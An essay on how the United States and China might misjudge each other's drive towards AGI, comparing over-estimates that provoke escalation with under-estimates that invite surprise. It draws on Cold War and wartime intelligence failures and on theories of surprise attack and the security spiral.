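# Misjudging a rival's AI ambitions: escalation, surprise and the US-China race

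## What can be misjudged about a rival, and the two errors

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and each government has to judge how far the other means to take it. Observers have reached opposite conclusions about China. In November 2024 the first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Several people who follow China closely disagreed. Steve Hsu, who had for years predicted that Chinese science would overtake the West's, concluded that there was no race after meeting investors, officials and researchers in Beijing and Shanghai, according to a summary that the writer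 Garrison Lovely appended to Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh came to much the same view in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, an essay with Kristy Loke for the magazine The Wire China.

If Washington over-estimates China's drive towards AGI, it may start a race where none existed, and if it under-estimates that drive, a Chinese advance may catch it unprepared. The translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a 2025 article from the Chinese army's newspaper, made this argument in almost the same words in 2026, except that the over-estimate concerned China's ambitions and the under-estimate concerned its "strategic awareness". The two differ because a government can understand what AGI might do to the balance of power and still spend its money on something else. The Chinese article,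 by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University, raises both worries from China's side, warning that inexperience with AGI makes it easy to over-estimate an adversary and that an adversary might use AGI for a surprise attack.

### AGI and the terms around it

Definitions of AGI differ enough to cause disagreements on their own. The commission's AGI "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. A government might well be pursuing AGI in the second sense with no interest in the first, and two analysts who agreed on every fact could then disagree about whether it was pursuing AGI.

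Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest it might be as far above humans as humans are above frogs, and might follow soon after AGI if AI systems take over the work of improving AI. US federal documents may now use the term for any AI, because on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new term covers exactly the same technologies as the old one, as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains.

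The rivalry centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Companies train them on advanced chips, specialised processors of which the largest American data centres hold hundreds of thousands. A large share of these chips comes from Taiwan, and the United States limits their sale to China through export controls.

Some strategists believe that whoever first controls AGI would gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Fear of that outcome can produce a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, the others respond in kind, and everyone ends up worse protected.

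*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind the case for racing: AGI is feasible soon, an actor that controls it when competitors do not gains a decisive advantage, a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and some other actor is already racing or probably will. Only the fourth is about the rival's ambition, but the urgency depends on it, because a state with no competitor in the race could take its time.

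### Goal, effort, nearness, and whose ambition

"China is racing towards AGI" packs several claims together, and an observer can be right about one and wrong about the next.

A state can misjudge its rival's goal. Beijing might want AGI, useful AI in every factory and hospital, or some of each. CNAS concludes that its goals are a "messy" mixture in which AGI is a rising priority but not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley. Goals also depend on beliefs. Katzke and Futerman (2025) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that the argument for racing assumes a state understands what superintelligence would be worth. Leaders who think superintelligence is science fiction have no motive to race, but they could acquire one fairly suddenly if they changed their minds.

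Effort is the money, chips and talent the rival commits to the goal. The usual mistake is to count all AI spending as AGI spending. In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged argument between a believer and a sceptic about Chinese AGI, the sceptic cites a much-advertised Chinese AI "megaproject" whose $300 million went to dozens of small research projects rather than a giant computing cluster.

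A government can also misjudge how far its rival still has to go. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a plan for how a US government project might manage its risks, lists wrongly believing there is a race and misjudging how close it is as separate mistakes, either of which could push leaders into taking dangerous risks. Estimates of a rival's progress are also hard to act on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists signs of progress to watch, including scores on tests of unfamiliar reasoning, the cost of training runs and effects on productivity, but warns against using them as automatic triggers for a strategic response. A test score does not measure military power, so a government that tied its response to one might escalate over a result that had not changed the balance of power.

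Last, an observer can mistake a company's ambition for its government's. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, has said "Our destination is AGI". CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) notes that Alibaba publicly embraced both AGI and superintelligence in 2025, but neither company speaks for the Politburo. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke make a similar point about America, where they think the real race is between private companies that invoke China when they lobby against regulation. Still, a government that has never set AGI as a target could adopt a company's project once it looked promising, so an analyst who reads only official plans may miss where a state programme would come from.

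### Why ambition is harder to see than capability

Outsiders can find evidence of a rival's AI capability. They can use and test its public models and look at their effect on the economy, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that this may reveal a deployed system's rough level fairly easily. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests that intelligence agencies watch how much electricity Chinese data centres draw and how many chips smugglers bring in. This is harder than counting missiles, because AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues write. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) stresses that AGI work goes on inside commercial clouds, where an outsider has trouble telling one computation from another. For a secret project, an agency needs spies or leaks, though there is still something physical to look for.

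A rival's ambition is also hard to judge, and better sensors would not remove this difficulty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a state as racing if its actions on frontier AI come mainly from the wish to reach AGI before others. On this definition, two countries could own identical data centres while only one of them was racing.

The remaining evidence is what people say, which is poor evidence here. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean "artificial general intelligence" or merely "general-purpose AI". In 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo stressed the development of 通用人工智能, and ChinaTalk's believer treats that as a turn towards AGI. If the term meant "general-purpose AI", the statement was ordinary industrial policy. Since September 2026, Chinese analysts have had the same problem with American terms, because a US agency that announces a plan for "super intelligence" may mean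 something as ordinary as a chatbot for passport renewals. Founders raising money also have reason to sound bold, and governments that want chips and trade have reason to sound modest. The people who would know best may be out of reach. Ó hÉigeartaigh has acknowledged that he cannot see into China's defence sector.

### The two errors as a table

The usual argument treats the rival's ambition as a yes-or-no fact and asks what follows when the observer is right or wrong about it.

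| | Observer believes the rival is racing | Observer believes the rival is not racing |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival is racing** | A true alarm. The observer races, deters or bargains, and the dangers of a real race remain. | An under-estimate. The rival's advance surprises the observer, perhaps when it is too late to respond. |
| **Rival is not racing** | An over-estimate. The observer escalates, and the rival may start racing in reply. | A true calm. Both sides can afford caution, and there is room for cooperation on safety. |

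Whether a mistake about the rival's ambition matters depends on the payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first set out the payoffs as supporters of the race see them. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The numbers only rank the outcomes. On this ranking, a state should race whatever its rival does, because racing gets it 4 instead of 3 if the rival doesn't race and 2 instead of 0 if the rival does. Misjudging the rival's ambition would then not change what the state should do.

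They then revise two of the payoffs. Mutual racing drops to 1, because haste raises the risk of catastrophe, and racing alone drops to 3, because the winner may not manage to dominate anyone. Now a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, but it still does better by racing against one that races (1 against 0), so its belief about the rival begins to matter. Racing is still never worse than holding back for any fixed choice by the rival, so the revised payoffs alone do not make it a mistake. The case against racing also needs the two philosophers' further claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race, which would lower the state's payoff from 3 to 1.

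The over-estimate cell rests mainly on the claim by Rendall and colleagues that China does not yet seem bent on superintelligence but may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold. If they are right, this error is self-fulfilling. An observer who wrongly believed in a race and escalated would soon have real evidence of one, and could not easily find out whether the rival would have raced anyway.

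The harm in the under-estimate cell depends on whether AI can give a decisive advantage. If a small lead is enough to dominate, a surprise could be fatal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it is enough, because a country might need to be many steps ahead and its competitors could catch up by stealing the model. CNAS adds that the state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, which may prove slow or unworkable. Anyone who accepts these doubts should fear surprise less but not ignore it, because some forecasters expect AI to speed up its own development so sharply that a lead of months could become a very large one.

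Judging a rival correctly does not guarantee safety either. If both countries are racing and both know it, they still have incentives to cut corners. The experts in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) disagree about whether the greater danger lies in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself. Better intelligence about a rival helps a good deal with the dangers of ambiguity, but perhaps not at all with those of the race.

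### Effects that cross the table

The table ties over-estimates to escalation and under-estimates to surprise. Each error can also produce the harm that people normally blame on the other.

A state that under-estimates a rival tends to learn of its progress suddenly. In January 2025 DeepSeek released a model called R1, and American commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment" while US technology shares plunged. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* cites this as an example of Westerners over-estimating China. That seems a fair description of the panic, since later analysis suggested that simply extrapolating existing trends would have predicted R1's performance, and analysts questioned the headline training cost. But investors would not have panicked if they had expected such a model, so the over-estimate grew out of an earlier under-estimate. Several analysts responded by calling for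 tighter measures such as export controls rather than a faster American programme, which is a milder reaction than a crash project but still escalates the rivalry.

Over-estimating one ambition can also hide a different one. According to Brookings, another Washington think tank, Chinese developers do build frontier models but compete mainly on efficiency, adoption, and putting AI into physical products. Hsu describes China as letting the Americans pay for the breakthroughs, then copying them and selling the results more cheaply, as the carmaker BYD has done to Tesla. An American agency searching for a Chinese Manhattan Project could miss all of this. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin similarly warns that a strategy based on an incomplete picture of China could do more damage than the threat it addresses. It is plausible that focusing on one ambition hides another, but the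 evidence is thin. American firms, including OpenAI, did change their policies on releasing models in response to Chinese companies' freely downloadable ones, which suggests some surprise. It does not show that they missed this development because they were worried about Chinese AGI.

### The rungs of escalation

"Escalation" covers steps of very different weight. Roughly from the mildest to the gravest, a state that fears a rival's AI can:

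1. spend more, and give AI projects first call on chips, power and government contracts;
2. loosen safety rules that slow its own developers;
3. close up its research, by keeping models secret and restricting where its scientists work;
4. deny the rival chips, equipment and know-how, as US export controls do;
5. steal the rival's models or secretly sabotage its projects;
6. attack openly, through cyberspace or with missiles aimed at data centres.

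A country can be on several rungs at once and can also move down. The Trump administration has promised to remove regulatory barriers in the name of winning the race, but it has also let Nvidia, the American chip designer, sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington is not racing consistently. The upper rungs are still mostly plans. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to steal AGI technology if China builds it first, and to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from building it.

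A state can misjudge its rival at any stage of escalation, but the stakes are higher at later stages. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a state that wrongly believes its opponent is training the most advanced AI yet in a particular data centre, perhaps because the opponent has begun to hide its work. The state considers firing missiles at the data centre, which would risk a nuclear war.

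## 1939 to 1993: what followed when states misjudged rival programmes

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe an imaginary missile strike, but governments have acted on wrong beliefs about a rival's programme before. Between 1939 and 1993 the United States overestimated a German atomic bomb, a Soviet missile force and a Japanese computer project. It underestimated the Soviet atomic bomb, the later growth of Soviet missile forces and a Soviet biological weapons programme. Historians now know roughly what each rival was doing, so they can check what the errors led to.

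### The German atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, telling President Roosevelt that very powerful bombs might now be possible. The letter also said that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over.

American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic laboratory in Chicago, wrote in June that the Germans could drop fission bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence about their programme, so he assumed that German physicists knew whatever the Americans knew and might have started earlier. The conclusion also suited him, because he wanted the American work to go faster.

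Compton correctly judged what the Germans knew but not what they would do with it. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022), Hitler decided against a crash programme that same month. His armaments chief and his physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers. The Germans misjudged their rivals at almost the same time, thinking it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed.

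The Allies corrected their error slowly. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress, partly because its agents could follow the physicist Werner Heisenberg's movements so easily and saw no industrial effort. General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but he would not close the matter while reports of German uranium stocks remained unexplained. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, a team of officers and scientists who followed the Allied armies into Europe, searched captured papers and laboratories, questioned scientists and tested river water for radioactivity. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Groves did not accept this until the Allies had seized the remaining people and equipment in the spring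 of 1945.

The American project continued because its purpose had changed. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told congressmen that the country was probably in a race, but in June he spoke of the race in the past tense. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos once it was clear there was no German competitor. In August 1945 the United States used the bomb on Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme.

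An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counts the Manhattan Project as a mistaken sprint. The project took 0.4 per cent of American output in 1944, and Soviet spies obtained secrets from it that let Moscow build its own bomb so quickly. The article accepts that the scientists were right to start in 1942, given how little they knew. It is harder to defend how little changed when they knew more.

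### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans wrongly concluded that Moscow would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA history of the affair, traces the error to Soviet secrecy, poor intelligence collection, biased analysis, deceptive Soviet announcements and the real success of the missile tests. With so little intelligence available, Air Force analysts based their forecasts of the Soviet missile force on their estimates of how many missiles Soviet factories could make.

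The forecasts varied widely. *The Growing Missile Gap*, an American article of the period, repeats the columnist Joseph Alsop's published figures. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, gives the November 1959 forecast by James Walsh, the Air Force's intelligence chief. A declassified U.S. Department of Defense history gives the government's joint estimate for 1959.

| Soviet ICBMs expected in | 1960 | 1961 | 1962 |
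|---|---|---|---|
| Alsop's published figures | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Air Force intelligence chief (mid-year) | 50 | 250 | 500 |
| Joint estimate (mid-year, on launchers) | 35 | 140–200 | |

By late 1959, Walsh had moved the Air Force's forecast of 500 Soviet missiles to mid-1962. Later accounts often say that the Air Force expected that many by 1960, which may be true of its forecasts in 1957.

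In April 1960 a small group of intelligence officers reported that they could find only one operational Soviet ICBM site, the test range at Tyuratam. The first successful Corona spy satellite flew that August and reduced the uncertainty. Day's *Of myths and missiles* dates the definitive proof to a satellite mission in late 1961, because until then nobody could rule out missiles in the parts of Siberia that no camera had covered. Daniel Ellsberg, who had advised on nuclear planning, later wrote that the 1961 estimate gave the Soviets exactly four ICBMs, against about forty American ones. The declassified estimate of September 1961 allows for 10 to 25 launchers, which would still have left the United States ahead.

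By then Washington had reacted by funding or speeding up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at the same time, Bird and Bird write. According to the Bulletin, this rush hastened the present situation, in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

But many people wanted the missiles anyway. The Air Force had been developing its Atlas ICBM for years before Sputnik. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out that the scare was useful to Democratic presidential hopefuls, and that John F. Kennedy consistently misdescribed the trend. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap. Kennedy still asked Congress for more missiles in March, and the American ICBM force kept growing until it levelled off at 1,054 in 1967. However, Bird and Bird credit the corrected estimate with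 putting weapons purchases on a more rational basis in 1962 and 1963.

### The missile gap as a comparison for AI

Several writers now apply this history to AI. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people misread Beijing's capabilities when they fear China would win if the United States slowed its AI development. *Do We Have an AI Gap*, from the trade press, argues that talk of a gap is again a convenient way to justify bigger budgets. Foreign Policy ran a more unusual version in autumn 2026, which Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля* summarises in Russian. It argues that Washington, which got the number of missiles wrong in the 1950s, may now be measuring the wrong thing in AI, because it looks at the technical performance of models while Beijing judges success by how widely people use them.

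The obvious weakness in the comparison, as CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out, is that AI has no simple measure like a count of battleships, missiles or bombs. Nobody could count Soviet missiles in the 1950s either, but a satellite was able to settle the dispute because everyone agreed on what a missile was and that the number mattered. Probably no photograph could do the same for AI. Rendall and colleagues consider assessments of AI so imprecise that two governments could reach different conclusions about the balance of power, and might go to war with both expecting to win. AI progress is also fairly easy to fake, according to Missy Cummings, an AI expert cited by the Bulletin, and a rival might spend heavily trying to match an ability that never existed. Khrushchev's boasts about his missiles worked in much the same way.

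But better measurement might not calm anyone. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* notes that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up or about to win. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. If that is typical, an AI version of the 1961 satellite count would settle less than the original did. A mistake about AI could also matter more, because AI already helps to build better AI, while a lead in missiles did not make it faster to build more of them.

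### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

A closer but less famous precedent concerned AI itself. In April 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a ten-year project to build what it called fifth-generation computers. These would store knowledge as logical statements, draw conclusions from it on many processors at once and eventually converse with people in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI pioneer at Stanford, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation* that Japan could dominate computing this way, and called for an American response.

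Their evidence was mostly the plan itself and Japan's recent record. MITI had helped Japanese firms overtake American ones in memory chips, and few people wanted to predict its failure again. Feigenbaum also had a stake, because he had co-founded companies that sold the kind of AI MITI was backing.

They were right about what MITI wanted but wrong to think that the project would probably work. This is close to one of Qian's complaints about American views of China today, that people mistake ambitions for achievements. The project's institute started with about 40 researchers on loan from companies, and the Japanese government spent about 54 billion yen on it over the decade, or roughly $400 million. The researchers built working parallel computers, but by then ordinary commercial machines had improved so much that few customers had a reason to want them. In 1992 MITI offered the software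 free to anyone.

The American reply cost more than the project that had prompted it. In October 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, published its plan for a Strategic Computing Initiative, which was meant to produce a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. DARPA had spent about $1 billion on it by 1993. The initiative did not produce the machine intelligence DARPA wanted, although it helped advance parallel computing and speech recognition. American companies also set up a joint research consortium in Texas, Congress relaxed antitrust law for such ventures, and Britain began its own £350 million programme.

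How much of this was due to Japan is uncertain. In their 2002 history of the initiative, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman attribute a large role to Robert Kahn, a DARPA official who had his own reasons for wanting a big push in computing. The Japanese project gave DARPA a rival that Congress could easily understand, but the Soviet Union was at least as useful an argument, and defence budgets were rising anyway under President Reagan.

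Japan did not respond to the American programme with a bigger one, and its own project ended more or less on schedule. The two countries were allies competing for markets, so neither had to worry that the other would use its computers to disarm it. That limits how much reassurance the case offers about the United States and China, but it shows that a state can overestimate a rival's AI project, spend a great deal in response and suffer little harm beyond the wasted money.

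### The Soviet atomic bomb

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, in Kazakhstan. In July the CIA had put the earliest possible date at mid-1950 and the most probable at mid-1953. An American weather plane picked up radioactive debris on 3 September, but a CIA memorandum of 20 September still gave mid-1953 as the likely date. President Truman told the public about the test three days later.

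Nobody in Washington doubted that Stalin wanted a bomb. Analysts thought that he was short of good uranium ore and that Soviet industry would need years to build the plants. They did not realize how much ore the Soviets were getting from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, or how much Klaus Fuchs and other spies had passed on from Los Alamos. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one that had destroyed Nagasaki.

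The surprise led to escalation. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash effort to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Edward Teller, who had wanted such a weapon since the war, and several allies in government used the Soviet test to argue for it. Truman sided with them on 31 January 1950. That spring his officials produced NSC-68, a policy paper that called for rapid rearmament, though the money came only after the Korean War broke out in June.

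Teller's hydrogen bomb had advocates before August 1949, but not the president's support. The surprise of the Soviet atomic test that month probably brought forward the decision to develop it, and perhaps made that decision possible. A correct forecast might have given Washington time to consider whether to seek an agreement first. Moscow may well have refused one, because Soviet physicists had already begun work on their own hydrogen bomb.

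### Soviet missiles in the 1960s

After the missile gap proved to be false, American officials began to underestimate the Soviet programme. In 1965 McNamara said publicly that the Soviets had given up trying to match the number of American missiles. They had not, and by 1972 they had more than 1,500 ICBMs to the Americans' 1,054.

McNamara's view was reasonable when he formed it. The Soviets had built few of their early missiles, which were clumsy and vulnerable. The United States was far ahead, and he saw no sign that they meant to catch up. But he seems to have given too little weight to how the American lead looked from Moscow. The Soviets had to back down over Cuba in 1962 while badly outnumbered, and many historians think this strengthened their determination to catch up. If they are right, the American build-up that followed an earlier misjudgement helped to create the Soviet programme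 that Washington went on to misjudge.

In a 1974 article in Foreign Policy, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared 51 forecasts of Soviet forces, made by American defence secretaries from 1962 onwards, with what the Soviets later deployed. Even the top of the forecast range reached the true number only nine times. Wohlstetter used this to attack the common belief that Washington always exaggerated the Soviet threat and so drove the arms race. He added that American spending on strategic forces had been falling, which did not fit the idea that the United States was racing.

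Michael Nacht, Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone were among those who disputed his conclusions in the same magazine. Because the series began in 1962, it left out the missile gap, the biggest over-estimate of all. It also counted only missiles and bombers, which left out Washington's other errors. In the same years, some American analysts mistook a Soviet air defence system for a defence against missiles. The Pentagon put several warheads on each missile partly to overwhelm such defences, most of which never appeared. The United States could therefore under-estimate one Soviet programme while over-estimating another, and react to the one it had over-estimated.

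The under-estimate mainly discredited the people who had made it. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside critics, known as Team B, write a rival assessment of Soviet aims. The panel assumed the worst about Soviet intentions, and several of its alarming claims about Soviet weapons later proved wrong. The under-estimate did not lead to a Soviet attack, or even to a clear Soviet advantage, since the extra warheads kept the United States ahead in warhead numbers.

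### Soviet biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, on advice that such weapons added little for a country that already had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, which prepared smallpox, plague and anthrax as weapons.

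American officials suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, especially after an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and the Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. They had underestimated it partly because Western experts had decided that biological weapons were not worth having and found it hard to imagine that the Soviets disagreed.

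The Soviets were also mistaken. Many of the officials in charge believed that Nixon's announcement was a trick and that the American programme had continued in secret. American counter-intelligence may have encouraged this belief, because it had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports about secret American weapons work. The Soviet Union therefore built up its enormous programme partly to keep pace with an American one that did not exist.

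The generals' fears only partly explain the Soviet programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading Soviet biochemist, wanted his country to catch up in molecular biology, and he found that the surest way to get money from the leadership was to present the field as a weapons question. Historians cannot easily separate his ambitions from the generals' fears.

The West's underestimate of the Soviet biological weapons programme did not lead to an attack. But for more than a decade Washington put much less pressure on Moscow than it might have done, and Americans were vulnerable to smallpox because routine vaccination had ended in 1972. Ignorance may also have prevented something worse, because if Washington had learned the truth in 1975, some officials would surely have wanted to restart the American programme. When Britain and the United States found out, they pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and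 in 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet programme had existed.

### Did the errors cause the outcomes?

| Case | Belief | Fact | What followed | Part played by the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bomb | Bombs possible by 1943 | No crash programme | Manhattan Project | Started it, but did not sustain it |
| Missile gap | 140–200 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961 | Between 4 and 25 | About a dozen attack programmes funded or speeded up | Hurried plans that already existed |
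| Fifth Generation | Japan could dominate computing | $400 million project, few users | $1 billion American programme | Helped to sell it |
| Soviet bomb | Most likely in mid-1953 | August 1949 | Order to develop the hydrogen bomb | Probably brought it forward |
| Soviet missiles | Moscow would not try to match American numbers | Over 1,500 ICBMs by 1972 | Team B and a swing to alarm | Discredited the moderate view |
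| Soviet biological weapons | Small or doubtful programme | Tens of thousands of staff | A hidden arsenal, never used | Delayed the Western response |

As a rough test, an over-estimate caused a programme if people did not want the programme before the alarm and gave it up once the alarm proved false. The Manhattan Project best meets the first condition, since few of the physicists who called for a bomb in 1939 would have done so without Hitler. The case is weaker for American ICBMs, which the Air Force was already building, and for Strategic Computing, which Kahn wanted for other reasons.

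None of the three programmes stopped when the fear behind it proved exaggerated. Groves carried on after Alsos, Kennedy ordered more missiles after McNamara's briefing, and DARPA was still spending in 1993, when the Japanese project had plainly achieved little. Fear of a rival seems to explain when a programme began, or when it got its money, much better than why it continued. By the time the over-estimate was discovered, each programme had staff, contractors and new purposes of its own. A government should therefore not expect that correcting an over-estimate later will reverse what it started.

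The effects of the under-estimates are harder to test, because accurate estimates might only have made the reaction earlier or milder. Of the three cases, only the Soviet atomic test came as a sudden shock and was followed by a major decision within months. None of the three ended in an attack on the United States.

Six well-known cases cannot show how often either error does harm. Historians write about mistakes that had large consequences and pay much less attention to accurate forecasts or to false alarms that officials sensibly ignored. The choice of cases can also determine the conclusion. The Bulletin uses two over-estimates to warn against needless races, while someone warning against complacency could cite Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Arab-Israeli war to support the opposite conclusion. Wohlstetter's method was fairer because he scored every forecast in a series, but he still had to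 choose when the series began and which weapons to count.

The list also draws heavily on American mistakes, because American archives are unusually open. The Soviet belief in a secret American germ warfare programme is known largely because the Soviet Union collapsed and some people who had worked on its weapons talked.

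## 1962 to 2021: theories of when fear provokes and when trust is exploited

American agencies expected the first Soviet atomic bomb about four years later than it came, and ten years after that they forecast a large Soviet missile force that did not exist. Starting with work on surprise attack, political scientists have since tried to explain why governments misread a rival even when they have good information, and what a government should do when it cannot tell whether it is underestimating or overestimating the rival.

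### Signals, noise and October 1973

In *Pearl Harbor*, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter (1962) found that there had been plenty of warnings before the Japanese attack of December 1941. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages at the time. In September 1941, for example, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report where in the harbour American warships were. The request looks like preparation for a raid in hindsight, but it looked like ordinary spying then because Japanese consulates in other ports were also reporting on shipping.

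Wohlstetter called the evidence that pointed to the attack "signals" and the mass of irrelevant or contradictory reports around it "noise". Analysts can usually tell them apart only in hindsight, and an agency that collects more information gets more of both. In a foreword, the economist Thomas Schelling added that the officials suffered from a "poverty of expectations". They had prepared for the dangers they already had in mind, such as sabotage in Hawaii.

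Richard Betts doubted that reorganising intelligence agencies could prevent such failures. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he blamed the worst mainly on leaders, who often dismiss correct estimates. His later book, *Surprise Attack*, likewise attributed surprise to political leaders' disbelief rather than a lack of warning.

Israel's failure in 1973 partly fits this account, though its analysts were also wrong. On 6 October, Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked together. Israeli military intelligence had been relying on what Israelis later called "the concept", the belief that Egypt would not fight until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. According to Mosaic's *Why Did Israel Fail to Heed the Warning Signs* (2017), Prime Minister Golda Meir took this view from her generals, and the Americans accepted it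 too. *Excessive Reliance on Deterrence Theory* (Cohen and Davis, 2012) shows that American officials thought an Arab attack illogical because Israel was so much stronger, and assumed until the attack that this strength would deter its neighbours.

Israel was indeed stronger, but Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, did not need to defeat it. He wanted to cross the Suez Canal, hold some ground and force a negotiation over the land that Egypt had lost in 1967. Israel had misjudged this goal much more than it had misjudged his army. Michael Handel argued in *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise* that a decision to go to war may not follow from the balance of forces when political gains matter more than military victory.

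In May, Israeli commanders had rated an attack as more likely than they would in October, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, had ordered a partial mobilisation. No attack came. Betts notes that Elazar later complained he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, so he had little influence in October, when he was right. By then Egyptian and Syrian troops were massing at the front and the Soviet Union was flying its citizens' families out of both countries. Israeli intelligence still rated war as unlikely. The general mobilisation began only on the morning of the attack, and more than 2,500 Israelis died in the war.

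After the 1973 Yom Kippur War, a commission under the judge Shimon Agranat recommended, among other things, that three organisations assess the evidence independently. Betts thought such remedies had both benefits and drawbacks, and he gives an example in his notes. In October 1973, officials disregarded fresh warning signs because they contradicted finished assessments. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American officials did the reverse and paid too much attention to the latest raw reports. A rule that corrected one of these habits would encourage the other. Fifty years after the Yom Kippur War, Hamas attacked from Gaza in what Stein (2024) calls the most serious surprise in Israel's history.

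Disbelieving predictions of war is also reasonable most of the time. Betts repeats a story about a British official who denied every such prediction during his service from 1903 to 1950 and claimed to have been wrong only twice. Few forecasters are right more often, but he was wrong about both world wars.

The Israeli security institute INSS (2024) disputes the emphasis on psychology. It argues that closed minds and groupthink cannot explain why strategic surprises at the start of wars succeeded throughout the twentieth century, because the people and organisations differed while the result stayed the same. But wars that began with a surprise are a biased sample. If a warning leads the defender to mobilise and the attacker then calls off the plan, there is no war to count, and the warning looks like a false alarm. Israel could not be sure whether this had happened in May 1973.

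### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Handel advised a vulnerable state to mobilise whenever it was in doubt, even at great expense. This may well be right if mobilising only uses up money and tires reservists, but a rival can mistake it for preparation to attack. Robert Jervis discussed that danger in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, where he compared two accounts of how states that misjudge each other end up in conflict.

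In the spiral model, a state that wants only security buys arms to protect itself and assumes everyone understands why. Its rival, which also wants only security, feels threatened and arms in reply. The first state knows it intends no harm, so it decides that the rival must be hostile, and it arms further. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, found American officials reasoning this way in 1949. Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that NATO was aimed only at aggression, and that any country that felt threatened by it should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when no one pursues. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to NATO was evidence of Soviet guilt.

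In the deterrence model, a state makes a concession to an ambitious rival in the hope of satisfying it. The rival takes the concession for weakness and demands more. When the state finally refuses, the rival does not believe it and pushes further than the state will tolerate. For example, Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938, and when they promised to defend Poland in 1939, he doubted that they meant it.

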